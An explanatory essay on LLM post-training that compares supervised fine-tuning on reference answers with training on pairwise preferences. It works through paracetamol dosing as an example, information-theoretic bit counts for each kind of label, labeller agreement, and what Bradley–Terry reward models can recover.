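# What information is lost when reference answers are replaced by pairwise preferences

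## What do a reference answer and a pairwise preference each tell a model?

A large language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The pretrained model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. *RLHF Book Full Text* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with fragments about governors, executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

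This further training, known as post-training, requires some record of what a good response is. One such record is a reference answer, a response that the developers consider good, written by a person or a stronger model. A pairwise preference, or comparison, is a label marking which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The two responses, called candidates, usually come from the model in training or a closely related model.

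Reference answers and pairwise preferences are both based on a specification, which is everything a response is required to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. A reference answer is an example of a response that meets the specification. A pairwise preference ranks one response above another, but both may fall well short of the specification.

### What one training record contains

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for an open-source post-training library, gives a minimal example of each kind of record. An imitation record contains the prompt "The sky is" and the completion "blue." A preference record contains the same prompt, a chosen response ("blue.") and a rejected response ("green."). The library's supervised trainer uses imitation records, while its reward-model and direct preference optimization trainers use preference records.

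The chosen response in this example is correct, so both records contain the same fact, but the preference format doesn't guarantee this. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense. It is better than the alternative shown, but every candidate for a prompt may be wrong. The TRL library nevertheless has a recipe for converting a preference record into a prompt–completion record by deleting the rejected response and renaming the chosen one. It has no recipe for the reverse, since a reference answer comes without a rejected response.

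Labellers often record how much better one response is, as well as which one is better. Some early work on preference training used an eight-point scale, on which a labeller could mark one response as slightly or very much better than the other. Feedback that includes this degree is called cardinal, and feedback that gives only the order is called ordinal. According to Lambert in *Lecture 8*, a 2026 lecture on preference data, almost everyone reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training and stores the ratings separately.

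### An example: the maximum dose of paracetamol

Suppose a user asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, a common painkiller. A reference answer might be: "Adults should take no more than 4 g of paracetamol in 24 hours, because more can damage the liver. People who weigh less than 50 kg may need a lower limit and should check with a pharmacist or doctor."

The content follows official advice. NHS's *Paracetamol for adults*, the British health service's page for patients, sets a limit of eight 500 mg tablets (4 g) in 24 hours and adds that people under 50 kg may need less. For prescribers, BASL's *Paracetamol Position Statement* (2022), from the British Association for the Study of the Liver, sets a daily maximum of 3 g for patients weighing 41 to 49 kg and 2 g for those weighing 40 kg or less. The clause about body weight matters because the standard limit can be too high for a light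 patient. HSE's *paracetamol dosing for adult patients under 50 kg*, a safety notice from the Irish health service, describes a 78-year-old woman of 34 kg who received four 1 g doses within 24 hours, which is the standard limit but twice the 2 g maximum for her weight. Her level of ALT, a liver enzyme, rose from 26 to 3,200 units per litre, and she spent a week in hospital before recovering.

Now suppose the developers have no reference answer and collect a comparison instead. Candidate A reads, "Please follow the directions on the label of your medicine." Candidate B reads, "The maximum is 6 g." A labeller sensibly marks A as better, because B is dangerous and A is merely unhelpful.

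| Part of the specification | Reference answer | Preference record |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 4 g in 24 hours | No figure in A; a wrong figure in B |
| People covered | Adults | Absent |
| Reason for the limit | Liver damage | Absent |
| Exception | Lower limit under 50 kg | Absent |
| Length | Two sentences | One sentence in each candidate |
| A response to avoid | Absent | B, relative to A |

Unlike the other rows, the last row shows information that only the comparison provides. A reference answer contains no example of a bad response, whereas the comparison marks a specific text as worse than another, though it does not record the reason. The labeller may have known that 6 g is too much, liked the word "please", or distrusted any figure given without a source, and the label would be the same in each case. If the developers applied the TRL conversion to this record, the resulting demonstration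 would teach the model to leave the question unanswered.

### Training on a reference answer

A reference answer that serves as a text to imitate is a demonstration, and the usual way to train on demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, give the quantity that the training minimises, its loss, in the form on the left below. The form on the right spells it out token by token:

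$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the demonstration, *D* the dataset, and π<sub>θ</sub> the model with parameters θ; *y<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t*, and *y<sub><t</sub>* is the tokens before it. Minimising this loss raises the probability of each token in the demonstration and, since probabilities sum to one, lowers the probability of the alternatives at the same position. In the paracetamol example, SFT raises the probability of "4" after the words "no more than" and lowers the probability of "6" and the other alternatives.

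The learner thus receives a target at every position in the text, but no indication of which positions matter. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, criticised the loss because it does not distinguish an important error, such as making up a fact, from an unimportant one, such as picking a different synonym. Suppose the model gives "4" and "6" a probability of 0.5 each, and later in the sentence gives "damage" and "harm" 0.5 each. Both positions add the same amount to the loss, −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69, although the wrong number could injure the reader and the choice of synonym is a matter of taste.

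Jiang and colleagues make a related point by rewriting SFT as a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses and receives a numerical reward for each. In that form, the reward is zero unless the response matches the demonstration exactly. "Eight 500 mg tablets a day at most" would get a reward of zero, although it is correct. Training a model on one wording usually makes similar wordings more likely too, but that comes from how the model generalises and not from any term in the loss.

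### Training on comparisons

A label such as "A is better" offers no text to copy, so the training needs an assumption that links labels to quality. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the probability as

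$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). With equal scores the chance is 50%. A lead of one point makes it about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Raising the score of *y*<sub>1</sub> pushes up the probability that it wins, and raising the score of *y*<sub>2</sub> pushes it down.

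The older way of using this assumption has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with an added output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and response. Writing *y<sub>w</sub>* for the preferred candidate and *y<sub>l</sub>* for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

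where φ stands for the reward model's parameters. Minimising it pushes up the score of the preferred candidate relative to the score of the rejected one. In the example, "follow the directions on the label" goes up and "6 g" goes down. No label fixes the score of a response that gives 4 g; that depends on what the reward model makes of its other training pairs.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to maximise

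$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

This raises the probability of high-scoring responses, while the second term pulls the model back towards π<sub>0</sub>, the model before preference training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the pull. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the pull keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of response and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, where the scores have some support. The reward model gives the complete response a single score, so this signal, unlike SFT's, has no separate target for each token.

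Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes the separate reward model. Its derivation begins from a known result: for any score *r*, the model that maximises the objective above is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Z*(*x*) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one, and it is too expensive to compute, because it involves a sum over all possible responses. Solving the equation for the score gives

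$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry probability contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term with *Z*(*x*) cancels. What remains is a loss that involves nothing except the language model and its starting point:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],\qquad s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\big]$$

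Here *s*<sub>θ</sub> is the score that the language model implies for a response. It is positive if the response has become more likely than it was under the starting model, and negative if it has become less likely. The gradient of the loss pushes up the probability of the preferred candidate and pushes down that of the rejected one, each measured against the starting model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL limit is still implicit in the loss, through its use of the starting model. Each pair also has a weight, which is larger when the current model ranks the pair the wrong way round. At the start of training, π<sub>θ</sub> equals π<sub>0</sub>, so both implied scores are zero and every pair has the same weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weighting could make the language model degenerate.

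For the paracetamol record, DPO lowers the probability of the whole answer "The maximum is 6 g". The label doesn't identify the figure as the error, even though the words "The maximum is" could equally begin a correct answer. It also doesn't specify that the probability taken from "6" should go to "4".

Most papers write π<sub>ref</sub> where the formulas above have π<sub>0</sub>, and call the starting model the "reference model" or "reference policy" ("policy" is the usual word in reinforcement learning for a system that chooses actions). These terms don't refer to reference answers, although the starting model has normally already learned from demonstrations through SFT. Where Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model, they made one by training on the chosen responses alone, in effect treating them as demonstrations.

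### Three uses of a reference answer

Developers train models to imitate reference answers, but they also grade other responses against them and use them as one of the two candidates in a comparison. Stiennon and colleagues did all three in their summarization work with a single filtered dataset of 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a summary written by the post's author.

The researchers first trained models to imitate these summaries. Reference summaries can also be used to score new ones, either automatically or by hand. An automatic measure called ROUGE counts the words and phrases that a new summary shares with the reference. *HoWToBench* (2026), a test of writing ability in language models, instead has people score three responses that fill a gap in a text, and gives them a reference paragraph whose score is fixed at 4 points. A marker who had the paracetamol answer could see at once that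 candidate B contradicts it and that candidate A omits nearly everything in it. The reference then informs the label, even if the model in training never receives its text.

Stiennon and colleagues also included the reference summaries among the candidates that their labellers compared, and measured each model by how often people preferred its summary to the reference. A reference used this way is just another candidate and can lose. On a second dataset, of news articles, the labellers preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference summary. When a good reference wins, its text enters the preference record as the chosen response, and the record for the paracetamol question would then include the 4 g, the liver and the body weight. The example above lost that content because the label gives only an order and neither candidate contained what the reference would have supplied.

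### Why developers moved to comparisons

The usual argument for preferences is that judging is easier than writing, though the cost of each label also matters. Rafailov and colleagues say that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, and Lambert calls this one of the core intuitions behind preference data, for AI judges as well as human ones. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, says that many of the team at first preferred supervised annotation because of its "denser signal". They came to think that a model trained by supervised fine-tuning learns the variation among annotators, including their poorest work, and cannot write better than the best of them. Annotators could still compare two responses that were better than anything they could have written.

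Many prompts also have no single right answer, so most of what a reference answer specifies for them is unnecessary. In a lecture, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. A reference answer would reward one poem and give the other no credit, while a comparison lets a labeller express a taste without having to define it.

The argument that comparing answers is easier than writing them is weaker for the paracetamol question. A labeller may be able to tell a good poem from a bad one just by reading both, but choosing between 4 g and 6 g requires the same knowledge as writing the answer. A labeller without that knowledge might well prefer candidate B, which at least answers the question. Even with training and close supervision, the labellers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, while the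 researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Developers still use demonstrations. In the sequence that Lambert describes as modern practice, SFT first teaches the format of answering, preference training follows, and a further stage of reinforcement learning covers tasks where a program can check the result.

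## How many bits does each kind of label carry?

The bit, a unit from information theory, can measure the information in both reference answers and pairwise preferences. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. An event with probability *p* gives −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits when it happens, so a one-in-eight event gives 3 bits and a certain event gives none.

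### The description length of a reference answer

A language model gives every token of an answer a probability, and these probabilities determine how compactly a computer could store the answer with the model's help. The number of bits it would need is the answer's description length:

$$L(y\mid x) = -\sum_t \log_2 \pi_0(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

The number of bits a demonstration carries is its SFT loss on the starting model, computed with base-2 instead of natural logarithms. A choice between two equally likely synonyms, for example, has a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69) in natural logarithms, which is 1 bit.

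The number of bits a label carries depends on the model as well as the text. *bits per sample*, a post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, uses the unfinished sentence "The sky is" as an example. A model that gives "blue" a probability of 0.001% gains 16.6 bits from seeing the word, while a model that gives it 90% gains only 0.15.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines of fine-tuning that uses less compute and memory, puts the usual loss on language-model datasets at around 1 bit per token. A 300-token answer that is slightly harder to predict, at 1.5 bits per token, has a description length of 450 bits. At the same rate, the paracetamol answer, with roughly 50 tokens, has a description length of about 75 bits.

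### The information in a comparison or a ranking

A label with two possible values carries at most 1 bit, no matter how long the candidates are or how much work the labeller does. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a model's work on a task for the first time. Their verdict was a win, a loss or a tie, which carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 1.6 bits.

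A predictable label carries less than the maximum. If a reward model already gives candidate A a 95% chance of winning, the label yields 0.29 bits at most, averaged over the two possible outcomes. Labelling errors also reduce the information. A label that is right with probability *p* carries at most

$$1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where *H*(*p*) is the uncertainty due to the errors. A label that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits, one that is right 75% of the time carries 0.19, and a coin toss carries none.

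Suppose someone knows the 450-bit answer and can convey it only by repeatedly choosing A or B. Without errors, each choice could halve the set of possible texts, so 450 choices would identify the answer. If each choice is right only 75% of the time, it carries at most 0.189 bits, and the minimum rises to 450/0.189, or about 2,400 choices. That minimum assumes ideal questions and an ideal error-correcting code, so a practical scheme would need more.

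A ranking can carry more information than a single comparison. Someone who ranks *K* responses picks one of *K*! possible orders, so the ranking carries at most log<sub>2</sub>(*K*!) bits, which is 1 bit for two responses, 4.6 for four and 15.3 for eight. Developers can split a ranking of eight into 28 pairs, but the 28 labels together still carry at most 15.3 bits, because many of them follow from the others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, the ranking already implies that A beats C, so a label for that pair adds no information.

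Grades also add information. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to choose among six grades, ranging from the first response being much better to the second being much better, which carry up to 2.6 bits. They also asked for a written justification of 10 to 50 words. At 1.5 bits per token, even ten words carry at least 15 bits, several times as much as the grade. Preference data is usually reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", which discards both the justification and the degree of preference.

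### How reliable are the labels?

The 75% accuracy is an assumed round number. Published studies usually report how often two labellers agree, which differs from how often one labeller is right.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts compared long research reports written by AI systems. At least three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. The researchers deliberately kept pairs whose reports were similar in quality, which lowers agreement. Professionals in *GDPval* agreed 70.8% of the time, counting a tie against a win or a loss as half an agreement. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, agreement among human annotators was nearly 80% on 300 sampled prompts.

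Turning agreement into accuracy takes an assumption. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and each labeller finds it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two labellers then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$a = p^2+(1-p)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\sqrt{2a-1}\big)$$

Agreement of 71.4% corresponds to an accuracy of 82.7%, and each label then carries up to 0.34 bits about the right answer. A more cautious calculation measures how much one person's label reveals about another's, which doesn't require a right answer. It uses the agreement rate as *p*.

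| Study | Agreement | Bits about another labeller's verdict | Bits about a shared right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | 71.4% | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| *GDPval* | 70.8% | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| *TaP* | about 80% | 0.28 | 0.49 |

The last column may be too generous, because shared errors raise agreement without raising accuracy. For example, two labellers who both fall for the same confident but wrong dose will agree with each other. For the research reports, the minimum number of labels for a 450-bit text is about 3,300 by one calculation and 1,300 by the other. The 2,400 from the assumed 75% lies between them.

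A model trained on Lv and colleagues' labels might exceed the 71.4% they treat as a practical ceiling, because the final labels are majority votes. If the experts' errors were independent, the majority of three would be right about 92% of the time, and a good model could match that majority more often than one expert matches another.

Reliability also varies a great deal from pair to pair. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a person, had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time overall, 73.9% when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. By the independent-error formula, the last two rates correspond to about 0.38 and 0.13 bits per label. The sample is small, but the gap led the researchers to test models only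 on the "much better" pairs.

*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern in 120 answer pairs. In 63% of disagreements between two annotators, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Forcing a choice between near-equal answers therefore adds labels that are nearly random.

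Average accuracy doesn't show this variation. Suppose half of a dataset's labels are certain and the other half are coin tosses. The labels are right 75% of the time overall, and they carry an average of 0.5 bits each if the learner knows which half is which, but only 0.19 bits if it doesn't. The strength of a preference is one clue to which labels are reliable, so discarding it loses the degree of preference and also reduces how much the learner can get from the labels themselves.

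Filtering is another way to raise reliability. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, much higher than in the other studies. They calculated it after keeping the three annotations per pair that agreed most and removing pairs on which even those three differed widely. It therefore measures agreement in the cleaned dataset, not agreement between typical annotators.

### Bits of text and bits about the task

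Reproducing an arbitrary answer word for word takes at least 2,400 comparison labels. Developers rarely want an exact copy, so comparisons are more practical than that number suggests. Most of the answer's 450 bits record which of many acceptable wordings the writer happened to choose.

Suppose the specification consists of ten independent yes/no requirements, such as whether to give a reason or mention an exception. There are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible specifications, so identifying the right one takes 10 bits, which requires at least about 53 labels that are right 75% of the time. For the paracetamol question, a learner might start with eight equally plausible limits, from 1 g to 8 g, which is 3 bits. Four yes/no choices add 4 more bits: whether to name the people covered, give the reason, mention the exception and keep to two sentences. The specification then takes 7 bits, compared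 with about 75 bits for the text of the reference answer.

The figure of 53 is again a minimum. A simpler procedure would test each requirement separately, using pairs that differ only in that requirement, and take the majority label. If each label is right 75% of the time, the majority of 19 labels is right 99% of the time, so ten requirements would take 190 labels.

The calculation also assumes that the learner already has the list of ten questions. If it instead has to find ten relevant requirements among 1,000 possible ones, there are about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> combinations, and identifying the right one takes 78 bits, or at least about 410 labels. The number of labels needed to convey a specification therefore depends on how much of it is already likely under the starting model. These counts exclude whatever the learner picks up from the text of the candidates.

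Thinking Machines makes the same distinction for demonstrations. The total loss during a first pass through a dataset gives the dataset's description length, which is an upper bound on what a model needs to store to memorise it. A model that only has to do well on new examples needs to store less, though how much less is still an open question, according to the study.

### Why fewer bits might teach more

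*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to argue for reinforcement learning. The paper compares SFT with reinforcement learning in which the model writes *k* solutions to each problem and receives a reward *R* for each solution, which is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if not.

In reinforcement learning, all the information useful for improving at the task is in the rewards, which carry at most *k* · *H*(*R*) bits per problem, and never more than *k*. The model also writes new solutions on every pass, while SFT repeats the same demonstration, but without the rewards this extra data doesn't help the model improve at the task.

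These few bits help the learner distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones. Features that make a solution correct correlate with high rewards, while irrelevant features, such as the choice of a synonym, do not. As the model samples more solutions, the effects of the relevant features accumulate and those of the irrelevant ones average out. A demonstration doesn't separate the two, so the learner has to absorb the useful structure and the incidental detail together. Morris and colleagues therefore predict that SFT will do worse than reinforcement learning when the model has very little room to store what it learns.

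*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, reaches the same conclusion. It describes a reward as a single bit that is entirely about whether a solution succeeds. Predicting each token of the solution yields far more bits, but most have little to do with success.

The main objection is that a reward carries even this one bit only when the model succeeds about half the time. *bits per sample* gives the example of a question with a one-token answer that the model gets right once in a thousand attempts. Seeing the answer gives the model about 10 bits, while finding out whether its own attempt was right gives it about 0.01 bits on average. The essay on inefficiency accepts this point and concludes that reinforcement learning works when the starting model is already within a few bits of the desired behaviour.

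### An experiment with 13 trained parameters

Morris and colleagues tested their prediction by restricting how much a model could change. Their method, TinyLoRA, is an extreme version of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. For each weight matrix *W*, the corrected matrix is

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

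*U*, Σ and *V* come from a decomposition of *W* that picks out its strongest directions, and the *P<sub>i</sub>* are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers *v<sub>i</sub>*. Many layers can share the same numbers, so the total number of trained values can be as small as one.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (about 7.6 billion parameters) on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote four solutions per problem over three passes through the data, and a program rewarded each solution whose final answer matched the reference answer exactly. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trained on worked solutions. For each update size, the researchers tried several learning rates, kept the best, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

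| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, less than half the description length of the 300-token answer. Reinforcement learning produced 90,000 rewards, but whatever the model learned from them had to fit into those 208 bits. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same accuracy.

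The paper's text gives the untrained model 76% on GSM8K, but a table for a second experiment, which trained on harder problems, lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 88.2% before training. Morris and colleagues took the untrained and fully trained results in that table from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). There, 88.2% is the score of Qwen-2.5-7B, the base model without instruction tuning, tested with greedy decoding (always choosing the most likely next token). The right baseline for the 91% and 95% is therefore 76%. The mix-up matters more for the second experiment, because the paper uses the base model's scores to calculate that 196 parameters retain 87% of the improvement from full training.

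The 76% is surprisingly low, since *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports 91.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K. Reinforcement learning with 13 parameters brought the model roughly to a score that its developers had already obtained without further training. Part of the gain may come from adapting to the prompt or putting the answer in a form that the checking program accepts. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the model may already have the necessary knowledge, so that training only has to change its style, for example by making its solutions longer. A change of format takes few bits, which would explain why such a small update suffices. This explanation would also make the experiment weaker evidence about learning to reason.

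Another weakness of the comparison with SFT is that the demonstrations were not the model's own text, whereas reinforcement learning used solutions the model had written. SFT may have done worse because the model had to imitate an unfamiliar style, not because demonstrations don't show which of their features matter. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the results might change if SFT used the model's own outputs. The essay on inefficiency asserts that SFT on a model's own successful solutions still does worse than reinforcement learning, but gives no measurements.

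The size of the effect also depends on the model. Llama, Meta's model family, reached 85% with about 500 parameters and barely improved with fewer than five. One possible reason for the difference between Llama and Qwen is that the Qwen models had seen similar problems during pretraining. All the experiments were in mathematics, and Morris and colleagues leave open whether the findings extend to science or creative writing.

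### What carries over to preferences

The reward in this experiment came from an exact-match check rather than from comparing responses, but the limit on information per label also applies to preferences. Thinking Machines derives the limit for policy-gradient methods, the type of reinforcement learning discussed here. Each update is the product of a direction, which depends only on the response the model wrote, and a number based on that response's reward. Only the number depends on the reward, so the update can't contain more information about the reward than the number does.

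A similar argument applies to DPO. Given the current model and the two candidates, only two updates are possible, one for "A is better" and one for "B is better". The update may change billions of parameters, but it contains at most 1 bit about the labeller's judgement. The same limit applies to a separate reward model. It can score millions of new responses, but those scores can't contain more information about the labellers than the reward model received from their labels.

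The claim that every bit is relevant applies less well to preference labels. An exact-match check depends only on the final answer, and the essay on inefficiency assumes that the reward perfectly captures the goal. A preference label depends on everything that sways the labeller, which may include length, tone or a confident manner. Because these features correlate with winning, their effects accumulate over many comparisons instead of averaging out. A comparison does filter out anything the two candidates share, so if both are polite, politeness can't explain why one won.

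Preferences have an advantage when the model rarely succeeds. If all of its solutions to a problem are wrong, an exact-match check gives each a reward of zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. A labeller can still rank two wrong answers, such as "6 g" and "follow the directions on the label". The comparison can carry up to one bit, but that bit is about which answer is worse, not what the correct dose is.

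## What does a model fitted to comparisons recover?

With unlimited labels, the limit on bits per label no longer matters, but a model still cannot recover some facts about the responses because no comparison depends on them.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, begin with the records themselves instead of assuming that hidden scores exist. Each record consists of a prompt *x*, a winner (the preferred candidate) and a loser. If *S*(*y*, *y′*) is the share of the records for prompt *x* in which *y* beat *y′*, the conditional preference distribution is

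$$\omega(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{S(y,y')}{S(y,y')+S(y',y)}$$

A model fitted to comparisons recovers the win rate of one response against another. If response A beat response B in 80 records and lost in 20, A's win rate against B is 0.8. Unlimited records would give the exact win rate for every pair that labellers compared, but no other information. The win rate is undefined for a pair that nobody compared.

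### When one score per response fits the win rates

The Bradley–Terry model replaces the table of win rates with one score for each response. Ten responses form 45 pairs, but their scores have only nine independent differences, so most tables of win rates don't fit any set of scores.

Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds of a preference, log(ω/(1 − ω)), equal the difference between two scores, and these differences add up along a chain. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each score difference is about 1 point, so A should lead C by about 2 points and win 88% of the time. If A beats C only 60% of the time, no scores fit all three rates. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that scores exist exactly when the log odds around every cycle of compared responses sum to zero. In this example, they sum to about 1 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.6.

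One reason for such cycles is that labellers notice some differences more easily than others. Xing models the log odds for a pair as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta^*$$

where Δ* is the difference in quality that the labeller would find after full consideration, β is the attention the pair receives, and η is a pull towards one response for other reasons, such as its position or format. (This β is unrelated to the one in DPO.) A win rate near 50% can therefore mean that two responses are about equally good, or that a large difference is hard to see. If attention is the same for every pair and there is no other pull, the scores fit. If attention varies, they generally don't. Xing found cycles larger than sampling noise would explain in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models.

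Win rates that pass the test may still measure the wrong thing. For example, a consistent preference for concise answers adds a fixed bonus to every concise answer, and Bradley–Terry scores can represent that bonus exactly.

### What training recovers when no score fits

Reward-model training still produces scores when the test fails. Pukdee and colleagues show that, up to constants, its loss is

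$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big]$$

Fitting a model to comparisons produces the scores whose predicted win rates are closest to the real ones, on average over the compared pairs. Pairs that appear more often have more weight, so the scores depend partly on which comparisons the developers chose to collect.

Xing gives an example in which this average reverses a ranking. A is the best of three responses, B is second and C is worst, and labellers compare each pair equally often. A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. Most labellers prefer the better response in every pair, yet the fitted scores put B above A and predict that B beats A about 53% of the time. This happens because the fitted order follows the average win rate when all pairs are equally common, and that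 rate is 60% for A and 64% for B. Such rates could arise if B and C have the same layout, which makes C's wrong figure obvious, while A's different layout makes its advantages harder to spot.

More data doesn't remove this error. Pukdee and colleagues trained small networks on artificial comparisons, some from a Bradley–Terry model and some from a version altered so that no scores could fit exactly. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the best-fitting ones in both cases. The predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the Bradley–Terry model and 6.6 for the altered version.

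### Margins and connections between responses

Even when scores fit the preferences, the comparisons have to link the responses. If labellers compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two groups, adding 5 points to both A and B changes no prediction for the compared pairs, so the data can't determine whether A ranks above C. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the classical condition for a fixed list of responses is that the comparison graph must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any response to any other. A response that never loses violates this condition, and the fit keeps improving as its score rises towards infinity.

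A reward model doesn't keep a separate score for each text. It computes scores from features that many texts share, so a comparison of two responses also affects similar ones. Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity for this setting as

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{Q}(f-g)}$$

Here *f* and *g* are any two scoring functions the model could learn, Δ*f* is the difference between the scores *f* gives the two responses in a pair, and *Q* is the distribution of responses on which the model will be used. The variance is taken within each prompt. Connectivity is low if two functions can agree on nearly all the compared pairs and still disagree about responses from *Q*.

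The other property is the margin, the true score difference between two responses. A wide margin leaves room for error before the order flips. The paper combines the two in a lower bound on the share of pairs that a fitted model ranks correctly:

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \sup_{k>0}\Big[\Pr\big(|\text{margin}|\ge k\big) - \frac{D\,C}{k^2\lambda}\Big]$$

*D* is a constant, and *C* grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks with more data.

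To test this on real data, the researchers trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. All four used the same frozen text representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the researchers tested them on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
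| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin but beats the two datasets that emphasise safety, which fits the idea that connectivity matters. But the evidence is thin, because there are only four datasets and one has the advantage of matching the test. HH-RLHF is also no more accurate than PKU-SafeRLHF, despite having nearly four times the connectivity and a slightly larger margin.

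### The missing zero point

Adding the same number *c* to every score for a prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged:

$$\sigma\big((r(x,y)+c)-(r(x,y')+c)\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)$$

The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) states the general result that comparisons identify scores only up to an additive constant. For reward models, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that this constant can differ between prompts, so the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt.

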